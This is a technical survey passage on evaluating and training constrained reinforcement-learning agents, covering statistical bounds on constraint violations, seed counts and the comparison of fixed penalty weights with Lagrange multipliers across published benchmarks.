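A policy that violates the constraint in 2% of episodes has a 13% chance of showing no violations in a 100-episode test. In a search over 343 sets of penalty weights, the size of one described in the next section, about 45 policies would show no violations even if all of them had a true rate of 2%. The designer would pick one of the 45 and accurately report no violations in 100 episodes, but the 3% upper bound would no longer be valid, because a search this large was almost certain to produce at least one test without violations.

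The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of episodes and test it on a fresh set. In 1,000 fresh episodes, the chosen policy would break the constraint about 20 times. If several finalists go on to the fresh test, the designer should also tighten the bound, for example by dividing the 5% chance of error by the number of finalists. With ten finalists, each needs 528 clean episodes instead of 299 to support a limit of 1%.

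Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training, creates the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared reporting the highest score reached during training with reporting the score at the end. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, this choice changed the scores by more than the actual difference between the algorithms. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's evaluation used a maximum of this kind. When DER was evaluated the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

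Yun and colleagues separated checkpoint selection from final testing. They trained every method with the same ten seeds, used periodic tests of ten episodes to pick one checkpoint per seed, and then ran 1,000 test episodes on each chosen checkpoint. Ten episodes are too few to tell a safe checkpoint from one with a 2% violation rate, so the short tests may well lead to the wrong choice. The longer test then reveals the mistake, so the choice doesn't inflate the reported safety rate.

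Choosing among seeds has a similar effect on task performance. For one additional experiment, Yun and colleagues used the best of their ten quadrotor policies, and said so. That policy was off its target path by 0.50 metres on average, compared with 0.61 metres across all ten. A paper that reported only its best run without saying so would make the method's error look about 18% lower than it usually is.

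### How many training runs?

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra seeds help by training eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of all eight CRAX tasks. They then calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the average to either end) as a percentage of the average. These figures combine return and cost.

| Seeds | Typical half-width |
|---|---|
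| 2 | about 90% of the average |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The interval narrowed slowly after five seeds, and the main experiments used ten. With ten seeds, its half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three harder tasks. On the hardest tasks, it was still near 30% with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and a reader could not have detected this from the three-seed results alone.

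With a threshold of 25 and an interval half-width of 22%, the average cost has to be below about 20.5 for the whole interval to lie under the threshold. With a half-width of 30%, it has to be below about 19.2. But constrained methods are designed to use the cost they are allowed, so their results tend to be close to the threshold. In the main CRAX results, 17 of the 192 average costs lie within 0.3 of 25, and new seeds could easily change whether these are labeled "safe" or "unsafe". One way to avoid this is to train against a slightly stricter threshold than the one used in the test.

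To plan a comparison of two methods, the tester needs the standard deviation between seeds, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a measured σ of 0.05. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points then takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes 99.

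Yes-or-no results for whole runs carry less information, so they require even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference 369. The share of runs that end up feasible is the same kind of measure. Few projects can do hundreds of runs, which is a good reason to report each run's constraint cost as well as whether it passed.

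The difference between penalised runs and an unpenalised control is often much larger. If all the penalised runs are feasible and none of the control runs are, a handful of each is enough. With three runs of each kind, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are feasible, and two of them separate the groups perfectly, so chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time. With five of each, the figure is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Fisher's exact test extends this calculation to results where the separation is imperfect. Eight feasible runs out of 10 against 2 out of 10 gives about 2%, while 7 against 3 gives about 18%, which is weak evidence.

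The formula for clean episodes also works for clean runs. If all ten training runs produce a feasible policy, up to 26% of future runs could still fail. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 successful runs in a row.

### Averages that resist outliers

Reinforcement learning results often include a few extreme runs, which can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the results. It varies less from sample to sample than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary mean.

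They pair it with bootstrap confidence intervals. To compute one, the tester draws a set of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. With several tasks, the tester draws separately within each task.

Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm on the Atari benchmark. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but good with about ten. However, ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. A single task would give only ten, and they warn that the bootstrap is less useful with a sample that small. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still recommends the bootstrap as the default. It suggests switching to Student's t intervals, which can be narrower, if the results roughly follow the distribution those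 intervals assume.

Both tools have a serious weakness when applied to constraints. The interquartile mean can drop the runs that broke the limit, as in the five-run example, where it gives a violation rate of 0%. The CPO quadrotor agents were safe in 70% of episodes overall, but their interquartile mean safety rate is 83.3%. Yun and colleagues avoid misleading readers by reporting both numbers and the result for the worst seed.

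The bootstrap understates uncertainty when every run has a perfect record. If all ten runs are 100% safe, every new sample drawn from them is also 100% safe, so the interval is 100% to 100%. Yun and colleagues report this interval for agents trained with a large fixed penalty on a lane-keeping task. The exact bound for ten successes in ten runs still allows a failure rate of 26% for new training runs.

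Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals are therefore better suited to return than to feasibility, which calls for exact bounds and the worst run. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. If the tester plots cost this way, the height of the curve at the cost limit is the share of runs that broke it, and the curve beyond that point shows by how much.

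### Testing the policy that will be used

Violations can disappear in a test if the agent always takes its most likely action (or the average one, when actions are continuous) instead of sampling. Suppose an agent has a 0.02% chance of stepping into lava at each of 100 steps. About 2% of its episodes will contain lava if it samples its actions, but none will if it always takes the most likely one. When the limit applies to an average, always taking the most likely action can also make a passing agent fail. Suppose the limit is an average of 6 lava steps per episode, and an agent takes a direct route with 10 lava steps 60% of the time and a lava-free detour otherwise. It averages 6 and just passes if it samples, but averages 10 and fails if it always takes the more likely route.

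Yun and colleagues tested their policies with the average action. The CRAX paper is less clear about how actions were chosen. Its main text describes the final results as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but according to an appendix, the reported costs come from training episodes, in which agents of this type normally sample their actions.

It makes sense to test whatever will be deployed, including any safety mechanism around the policy. Yun and colleagues' method passes each proposed action through a layer that changes it if necessary to keep the quadrotor below the ceiling. The policy was safe in all 1,000 episodes with the layer in place, but the same network broke the limit in every episode when they removed the layer after training.

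### A protocol

These steps apply to a limit on the share of episodes with a violation. For a limit on average cost, the tester would replace the binomial bounds with intervals based on one cost per episode.

1. Before training, write down the limit, the minimum return, the training budget, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and whether the agent will sample its actions in use.
2. Train about ten agents with the penalty and ten without it, using the same algorithm and budget. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of roughly this size, followed by a calculation of how many runs the comparison needs. Large differences may need no more.
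3. Choose one checkpoint per run on a separate set of episodes, with the same rule for both groups. Keep every run, including those that failed to learn.
4. Test each chosen policy on fresh episodes, with new layouts or starting positions if the claim is meant to cover them. For a limit of 1%, use at least 299 episodes and preferably 1,000 or more.
5. Compute exact bounds for each policy and label it as passing, failing or undecided. A policy below the minimum return fails whatever its violation rate.
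6. Report how many runs passed in each group, the worst run, and the return of every run. Compare the two groups with Fisher's exact test.

Suppose the violation limit is 1% and each policy is tested on 1,000 fresh episodes. Nine of the ten penalised agents have 4 violations or fewer and reach the minimum return, while the tenth has 41 violations. All ten control agents fail on violations. If the penalty had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,400 times, so the penalty clearly makes a difference. Each of the nine agents also meets the limit, with 95% confidence for any single agent chosen before testing. It is less certain how reliably training with the penalty produces a successful agent. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 56% to nearly 100%, so the designer should test every newly trained agent before using it.

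## How often does tuning penalty weights by hand succeed?

Tuning by hand means training an agent, testing it, changing the penalty weights and training again. How often this works depends mostly on how many constraints there are and how much they interfere with the task. The clearest count comes from Roy and colleagues, who trained 399 agents in their lava arena with different fixed weights and found that nearly all the combinations failed once there was more than one constraint. But other experiments have found fixed penalties that work well, sometimes across a wide range of weights.

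### The search in the arena

The agent had to reach the green tile while meeting one, two or all three of the earlier requirements on the marker, the lava and its energy. For each requirement, Roy and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for each combination of weights, which took 7 runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

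| Requirements | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All seven agents met the limit, and those with weights from 0.1 to 2 also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two agents met both limits and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No agent met all three limits and reliably reached the goal |

Most of the 49 agents either broke a limit or navigated poorly. The marker requirement was easy to meet because it hardly affects navigation. The agent controls movement and turning separately, so it can walk one way while looking another. The lava is in the agent's way, so avoiding it takes extra time.

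The two successful pairs of weights were (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1). If the weights follow the order in which the paper lists its penalties, the first is for looking away from the marker and the second is for lava, so both pairs penalize lava much more heavily.

No runs succeeded once the energy requirement was added. If the requirement had been harmless, the two successful pairs should have kept working with all seven energy weights, giving 14 successes. Either the requirement upset both pairs at every weight, or the two original successes were partly luck.

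### Why the odds shrink

If constraints don't interact and two of the seven weights work for each constraint, then 29% of the settings work with one constraint, 8% with two and 2.3% with three. A designer who picks settings at random would need an average of about 3.5, 12 and 43 training runs, respectively, to find one that works, and about 276,000 with ten constraints.

This model predicts four successes among the 49 pairs and eight among the 343 triples, so the arena results were worse than predicted. One likely reason is that a heavier lava penalty makes the goal and the energy penalty matter less by comparison, so an energy weight that works with one lava weight may not work with another.

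A search can also miss workable weights because its grid is too coarse. Seven values spread over a hundredfold range are, on average, a factor of 2.15 apart. If the workable range for a weight spans only a factor of 1.5, a grid with those values spaced evenly on a log scale has about a 53% chance of including one inside it. For three weights with ranges this narrow, the chance of including a workable value for all of them is about 15%.

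### Multipliers in the same arena

Roy and colleagues then let the algorithm adjust the weights as Lagrange multipliers. They tested five limits: at most 10% of steps looking away from the marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit and below the minimum energy. When they imposed the limits one at a time, the agents met each one and solved the task within 3 million steps, on average over five seeds.

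With all five together, as mentioned earlier, the agents met the limits but never learned to reach the goal, even in 10 million steps. Part of the difficulty came from the way the method kept its multipliers from growing without bound. It computed them as

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)],

where zₖ rises while the agent violates constraint k, and a₀ is a dummy value for the main reward. The weight on the main reward, λ₀, is whatever remains after the constraints have taken their share, so all the weights add up to 1.

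To test this normalisation, Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced it with a feasible constraint and trained for another 2.5 million. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed.

But normalisation can leave the task with almost no weight. If a₀ is 0 and all five constraint parameters have risen to 3, the main reward has a weight of about 1%. The agent then has little reason to move towards the goal, especially if moving means breaking limits while it learns.

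The first remedy was the minimum success rate described earlier. This success constraint has its own multiplier, so failing at the task now creates pressure to improve, but the agent receives the success signal only when it reaches the goal, which may be rare early in training. The second remedy, the "bootstrap" constraint, also applies the success multiplier to the main reward, which includes the small rewards for getting closer to the goal. The main reward's weight becomes the larger of λ₀ and the success multiplier. In the example above, a success parameter of 3 would raise that weight from about 1% to 16.5%.

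The success constraint alone was eventually enough, but the agents learned the task much faster with the bootstrap constraint. The same method worked when Roy and colleagues replaced soft actor-critic with another algorithm, TD3. It also worked with four limits on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump-pads, though training there took up to 50 million steps.

### Comparing the two approaches

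The search over three weights used 343 × 3 million steps, or about 1.03 billion. The final experiment used multipliers to handle five constraints, with five seeds of 10 million steps each, or 50 million in total. The multipliers therefore handled more constraints with about one-twentieth as many steps, though the two experiments differ in several other ways.

The fixed-weight agents trained for only 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Some of the 343 fixed-weight agents may have had usable weights but needed more training.

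Each combination of weights also had only one training run. If three combinations in the grid each produced a good agent 30% of the time, a search with one run per combination would miss all three about 34% of the time. The two successes among the 49 pairs are equally uncertain, because a second run with the same weights might have failed.

The testing procedure favoured the agents with multipliers. Roy and colleagues tested each fixed-weight agent on 1,000 episodes, but tested the agents with multipliers on only ten at each evaluation. They then averaged the multiplier agents' results over five seeds, which can hide a single agent that breaks a limit.

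The 50 million steps also exclude the work of developing the method. The plain version failed with five constraints, so the designers had to add the success and bootstrap constraints. They also ran preliminary experiments to decide how often to update the multipliers.

The experiments with multipliers covered one, four and five constraints, while the search covered two and three. The five-constraint experiment included the same three requirements as the search, at the same levels, and its result shows that a policy can meet all three and reach the goal, even though the search failed to find one. A useful further test would be to train new agents with the final multipliers as fixed weights. If those agents succeeded, the main problem with fixed penalties would be finding the weights. If they failed, that would suggest that adjusting the multipliers during training matters in itself.

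The experiment is therefore good evidence that an uninformed grid search quickly requires too many training runs, but weaker evidence that fixed penalties can't enforce three constraints. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge and better search strategies can make tuning easier, and engineers sometimes succeed with far more terms. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites work on robot locomotion that used 16 reward terms with 11 distinct weights. A grid search with seven values per weight would need about 2 billion training runs, so the engineers must have found the weights another way.

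Roy, the arena study's lead author, later included it in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Roy concludes in the thesis that specifying rewards has no universal solution and that designers need to choose tools to suit each application.

### Weights that don't transfer

Even with a single constraint, the right weight for one robot may be useless for another. In an early example from the original work on CPO, Achiam and colleagues rewarded a four-legged simulated robot, the "ant", for running around a wide circle, but allowed it to use only a narrow strip through the middle. Each step outside the strip incurred a cost of 1, and the limit was 10 per episode of up to 500 steps. They tried fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the robot had very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to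 earn any reward.

The failure at a weight of 5 looks like a failure of training, so the workable range may not be confined to weights between 1 and 5. The robot can run back and forth inside the strip to earn reward without a penalty, so standing idle is not the best policy at any weight. The heavier penalty probably discouraged the robot from moving before it had learned to run. Starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to 5 during training might have fixed this.

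Tessler and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots, each of which had to keep its average torque (motor force) below 25% of the maximum. They used the same weights for every robot and trained for a million steps. Each cell below gives the torque, then the return.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
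| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 worked well on the ant, stopped the half-cheetah from doing its task, and failed to enforce the limit on the swimmer or the humanoid. Tessler and colleagues explain that robots with high returns need larger penalties, which can outweigh the reward of robots with low returns. Returns also grow during training, so a penalty that suits the final policy may outweigh the reward at the start.

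The adjusted multiplier compares less favourably when the 25% torque limit is applied strictly. On three of the robots, it left torque slightly above 25%, which the paper counts as "near feasible". Under the strict limit, the best choice is the agent with no penalty for the walker and the fixed weight of 0.1 for the hopper. On the half-cheetah, only agents that earned no reward met the limit. The multiplier has a clear advantage on the swimmer and the humanoid, but on the ant it beats the fixed weight of 0.1 by only 2%.

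The differences between these runs are also noisy. Tessler and colleagues tried a fourth fixed weight, 0.00001, far too small to affect behaviour much, yet the swimmer's return fell from 94 to 65 and the hopper's from 2,611 to 1,768. Most of that must be variation between training runs, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

Weights may not transfer even between two implementations of the same task. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the half-cheetah experiment with different PPO software and nearly the same settings. In the original, a weight of 0.1 was already so strong that the robot earned nothing. In the repetition, a weight of 1 left the torque at 39%, well above the limit, with a return of about 1,500. At weights of 10 and 100, the robot stopped using its motors. Any workable weight was therefore below 0.1 in one implementation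 and above 1 in the other. The post suggests that PPO's limits on how far each update can change the policy, along with less frequent updates, may have weakened the penalty.

### Fifty settings for changing lanes

Random search is a common alternative to a grid. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) used it in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* to choose two penalty weights for a simulated car learning to change lanes on a motorway. The car had to drive close to its desired speed, keep right where there was room, and avoid changing lanes too often. They sampled 50 settings of the weights and averaged ten training runs for each. None of the settings achieved both high speed and few violations, as each produced either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few.

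Part of the problem was that the penalties didn't match the rules. The comfort rule allowed two lane changes in ten seconds, but the penalty applied to every lane change. The other rule required the car to move right only when there was a gap of at least ten seconds, but its penalty grew the farther left the car drove, even in heavy traffic. No choice of weights could make these penalties match the actual rules. A failed search may therefore mean that the designer chose the wrong penalty terms.

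Constrained Q-learning, which did best, removes forbidden actions both when it estimates future rewards and when it chooses an action. It was the only method to satisfy every constraint at every step, and the car still drove fast. But it could check all the rules while driving, whereas the penalised agent had a similar check only for unsafe lane changes and had to learn the other two rules from its reward. The result strongly supports checking rules directly where possible, but it isn't a comparison of two ways of setting weights.

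### Where fixed penalties worked

The study of formal-language constraints by Quint and colleagues is much more encouraging. Their rules banned certain sequences of actions, such as "dithering" left and right or moving in the same direction four times in a row. A small program tracked how close the agent was to breaking each rule, and the agent could see this. On Atari games, they tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.01, training for 10 million steps with at least 15 pairs of training and test seeds. The table shows the settings that produced the fewest violations.

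| Game and rule | Violations per 100 steps, ordinary agent | Violations per 100 steps, penalised agent | Change in reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 13.59 | 0.45 | +9% |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | −3% |
| Breakout, paddle far from ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | +16% |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 9.74 | 2.71 | −17% |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 | 0.081 | −29% |
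| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 10.88 | 5.39 | −1% |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 | 0.00 | −2% |

Violations fell by a factor of ten or more in four of the seven cases. Rewards for the ordinary agents varied widely, so most of the changes in the last column could be noise. An eighth rule, keeping away from enemy bullets in Space Invaders, was not binding because even the ordinary agent never broke it.

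These results show that fixed penalties can change behaviour a lot with little loss of performance. Quint and colleagues set no threshold for these games, so the results can't show whether the penalties enforced a limit.

The ordinary Atari agents also lacked the extra information about the rules, so the table alone can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the penalty. The study's robot experiments can separate them because they include agents with the extra information and a penalty weight of zero. On a task where a robot arm must reach a target without using too much force, the ordinary agent averaged 0.61 violations per episode. The extra information alone reduced this only slightly, to 0.59. Adding a penalty weight of 1 cut it to 0.02, and weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 all eliminated violations.

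The task reward still depended on the weight. The average return was −6.6 for the ordinary agent, compared with −5.3 at a weight of 10 and −13.4 at 1,000. This fits the earlier advice to use the smallest sufficient penalty.

The half-cheetah, a running robot, was more difficult. A penalty weight of 10 reduced dithering violations from 83 to 62 per episode and raised the return from 1,555 to 2,524. A weight of 1,000 reduced violations to 17, but the return fell to 639.

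*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports further results in favour of penalties, from an agent that had to explore a small grid as evenly as possible while meeting a safety constraint. Across penalty weights spanning several orders of magnitude, larger weights steadily reduced violations, and the agent explored about equally well once it met the constraint. Late in training, the penalty method met the required tolerances substantially more often than a tuned method that adjusted its multiplier. The wide range of workable weights contrasts with the narrow range found in the arena, though the task was much simpler and the goal was exploration instead of an ordinary task reward.

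Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested a fixed penalty on a simulated 60-kilogram, four-legged robot that had to walk forward without tilting more than about 10 degrees. An agent trained without penalties tilted by more than 30 degrees, so the limit was binding. With a fixed penalty whose weights were chosen by grid search, the agent violated the limit only three times in 25,000 steps, including during training. A method that gradually adjusted its multiplier did worse, with tilts of around 20 degrees.

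The fixed penalty slowed the robot to about 0.3 metres per second. With ROGER, the method the paper proposes, the robot reached 0.6 metres per second, as fast as the robot without penalties, and had one violation in 50,000 steps. ROGER recalculates the weights at every step, increasing the penalty as the robot approaches its tilt limit and reducing it when the robot is upright. A fixed weight has to be strong enough for the riskiest moments, so it can be too restrictive the rest of the time.

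### Cheaper ways to search

For a single constraint, a designer can use bisection instead of a grid search, starting with one weight that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly trying a value between them. Outside reinforcement learning, Ramirez and colleagues used bisection to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. They needed seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, two to find the starting weights and five to narrow the range. They note that a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run.

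The arena search also used seven runs for one constraint, but bisection narrows the range of possible weights further. Over the same hundredfold range, five halvings on a logarithmic scale leave an interval only about 15% wide. However, bisection assumes that a heavier penalty reliably reduces violations, and a noisy training run can make it search the wrong half of the interval. It also has no simple equivalent for several constraints, because changing one weight can change the right value of another.

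An algorithm can also choose among a few candidate weights automatically. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. The paper compares two sets of five weights between 0 and 5, one evenly spaced and one with more low values (0, 0.5, 1.12, 2.5 and 5). Under a strict cost limit of 5, the two sets performed similarly. Under a looser limit of 40, the set with more low values raised the score on a drone task from 0.45 to 0.65. Loose limits need only light penalties, so a search should include more small weights when the limit is high.

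Giving every constraint the same weight makes the search much smaller, but it can exclude the weights that work. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests this on a task with a forbidden disk and a lane to stay in, using a search method that samples many candidate solutions and concentrates on the best ones. With a shared weight of 0.1, all 20 runs reached the goal but crossed the disk, while only three left the lane. Weighting the more important constraint 25 times as heavily as the other prevented violations of it in the example shown, but users have to find the right ratio again for each environment.

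The closest successor to the arena study, which shares two of its authors, identifies another reason why a chosen weight may not behave as expected. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, examine GRPO, an algorithm widely used to fine-tune language models. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and scores each one by how far its reward is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If the designer adds the penalties to the reward first, the effective weight of a cost C becomes

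w × σ_C / σ_S,

where w is the chosen weight, σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost within the group, and σ_S is that of the combined reward.

If every attempt in a group reaches the goal and the attempts differ only in how much lava they touch, σ_S equals w × σ_C, so the effective weight is 1 whether the designer chose 0.01 or 10. In a group where the attempts differ mainly in whether they reach the goal, a weight of 0.01 has an effective weight close to 0.01. The same setting can therefore have almost no effect early in training and a decisive effect later, once the agent reaches the goal every time.

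Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that changing one weight no longer changes the scale of everything else. They tested this with adjustable multipliers on a 10-by-10 grid where 20% of the tiles were lava and the agent also had to keep its battery charged. They set a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Learning was more stable than when they combined the reward and costs before standardising. A designer who sets weights by hand faces the same scaling problem, so a weight tuned under one method may need retuning under the other.

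## Do constrained methods do better than a fixed penalty on the same budget?

Most methods that adjust the penalty during training keep agents within a cost limit far more reliably than a fixed penalty weight does. It is less clear that they achieve higher returns, because settings unrelated to the constraint can triple an agent's return. The main evidence comes from CRAX, in which Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million environment steps per run.

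### Eight tasks and one penalty weight

CRAX has eight simulated robot tasks. A small spherical robot travels between goals, moves in circles or pushes a block. A humanoid moves forward under a speed limit or a low ceiling, a two-legged walker avoids hazards on its path, a six-legged robot walks with some feet raised, and a robot arm reaches for a target. Each task has three difficulty levels. For example, the six-legged robot must keep two feet off the ground at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3.

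Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO, which ignores the cost, and seven safe methods on each of the 24 combinations of task and level. Throughout, they used the ten seeds, 128 test episodes and cost limit of 25 described earlier.

One of the seven methods, PPOCost, is ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1.0 on every task and level. The other six use the threshold of 25 during training.

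As before, a win means the highest return of any safe method. The last column gives each method's highest average cost on any of the 24 combinations.

| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Wins out of 24 | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 | 1,244.7 |
| Fixed penalty (PPOCost) | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 | 25.3 |
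| PID Lagrangian | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 | 26.5 |
| Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 | 480.5 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 | 36.3 |

At level 1, the fixed penalty was safe as often as PPO-Lagrangian. At the harder levels, the fixed penalty usually failed, while PPO-Lagrangian was always safe. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can rise when a task has more hazards or a tighter rule, but the fixed penalty's weight was 1 throughout.

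Three of the 24 limits were not binding, since plain PPO met them too. Of the other 21, the fixed penalty met nine and PPO-Lagrangian met 20.

The percentages understate the difference. Over all 24 combinations, CRPO was safe on 58% and the fixed penalty on 50%. Most of CRPO's failures were within two units of the limit, whereas nine of the fixed penalty's 12 failures were at more than twice the limit. If the pass mark were 27.5 instead of 25, both Lagrangian methods would pass on all 24 combinations, and the fixed penalty would still pass on only 12.

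### Reliability against return

PPO-Lagrangian was reliable but earned low returns on the hardest tasks. At level 3, its agents earned between 12% and 15% of the winner's return when travelling between goals, reaching for a target and pushing a block. P3O and FOCOPS won far more often, but P3O exceeded the limit on seven combinations and FOCOPS on four.

Which of these records is better depends on what happens after training. A designer who tests every policy and can discard some might start with P3O or FOCOPS. If an agent will be retrained often with little testing, PPO-Lagrangian's record is more reassuring, though testing would still be sensible.

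The fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian were both safe on 11 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward on seven of them and the fixed penalty on four. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, such as 887 against 844 for the humanoid under the strictest speed limit. The fixed penalty had one clear win, on the walker's hazard path at level 3, where its agents earned 4,303 at a cost of 8.9 and PPO-Lagrangian's earned 2,076 at a cost of 14.8. Plain PPO broke the limit there, so the constraint was binding.

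When a weight of 1 happened to suit the task, the fixed penalty lost little or no return. Its main weakness was that it often left the agent far outside the limit.

### Was the weight too low, or was the training poor?

The published averages help to show which of these explains the fixed penalty's failures.

In seven of the fixed penalty's 12 failures, another method found a policy with a higher return and a cost below 25. At level 1 of the block-pushing task, PPOCost had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 150.8, compared with 64.3 and 24.4 for FOCOPS. The FOCOPS policy scores higher under every possible penalty weight, so training had not found the best policy for PPOCost's penalized reward. This comparison is slightly rough because the published totals are undiscounted, while the agents learned from discounted ones. A heavier penalty might still have reduced the cost, but a low weight can't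 fully explain the failure.

The two failures on the humanoid's ceiling task look different. The agents earned a reward of about 3,700 per episode, and the penalty subtracted only 34 at level 2 and 58 at level 3. No safe method earned as much, so breaking the limit gave a higher shaped return. A heavier penalty weight is the obvious thing to try here.

The hyperparameter sweeps in the same paper suggest why training went badly on block-pushing. PPO's clip setting limits how much an update gains from making an action more or less likely. At 0.3, the value in the main experiments, an update gains nothing more once an action's probability has moved 30% in the favoured direction. Tomilin and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 0.1, with three seeds and 300 million steps.

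| Method, block-pushing at level 1 | Return (cost), clip 0.3 | Return (cost), clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PID Lagrangian | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |

FOCOPS doesn't use a clip and earned 50.3 in the same sweep, so it fell from first place to last when the three PPO-based methods used the smaller clip of 0.1. At that clip, all three also earned more than the 64.5 that plain PPO had earned in the main experiment with a clip of 0.3 and no constraint on cost, so the constraint wasn't holding down their returns.

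The three methods also became almost indistinguishable. In the main results they had earned 26.6, 17.2 and 47.7 on this task, but much of that spread probably reflected how well each method coped with an unsuitable PPO setting rather than how it handled constraints. If the pass mark is applied strictly, only PPO-Lagrangian is safe at a clip of 0.1, but costs of 25.1 and 25.9 from three seeds are weak grounds for a ranking.

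The effect was also large on the arm-reaching task, where PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 38.0 to 108.7. It was small on the task of travelling between goals, where the return rose from 33.9 to 37.2. The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the clip. On the easiest ceiling task, a Lagrange multiplier gave a return of 4,988 with soft actor-critic and 2,719 with PPO, and both versions were safe.

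The number of wins in CRAX is therefore fragile. The safety percentages for most constrained methods are more robust, because their costs barely changed in the sweeps. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate from 3 to 30, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed within 0.5 of the limit on the goal and block-pushing tasks, but on arm-reaching it rose to 28.3 at the highest rate.

Sauté was the exception. It uses the threshold, but its penalty for exceeding it is fixed. On the goal task, agents had a cost of 93.6 with a penalty of 1 per step. Raising the penalty to 20 reduced the cost to 12.2, but the return was −11.2. Evidently, giving a method the threshold is not enough if someone still has to choose its penalty by hand.

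### Other limits, and learning from images

To change the limit, a designer can give a constrained method the new number and retrain. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and its cost followed the limit on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced return much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

A different limit would change only whether PPOCost's agents count as meeting it. At level 1, they met a limit of 25 or 35 on seven of the eight tasks, but clearly met a limit of 15 on only four.

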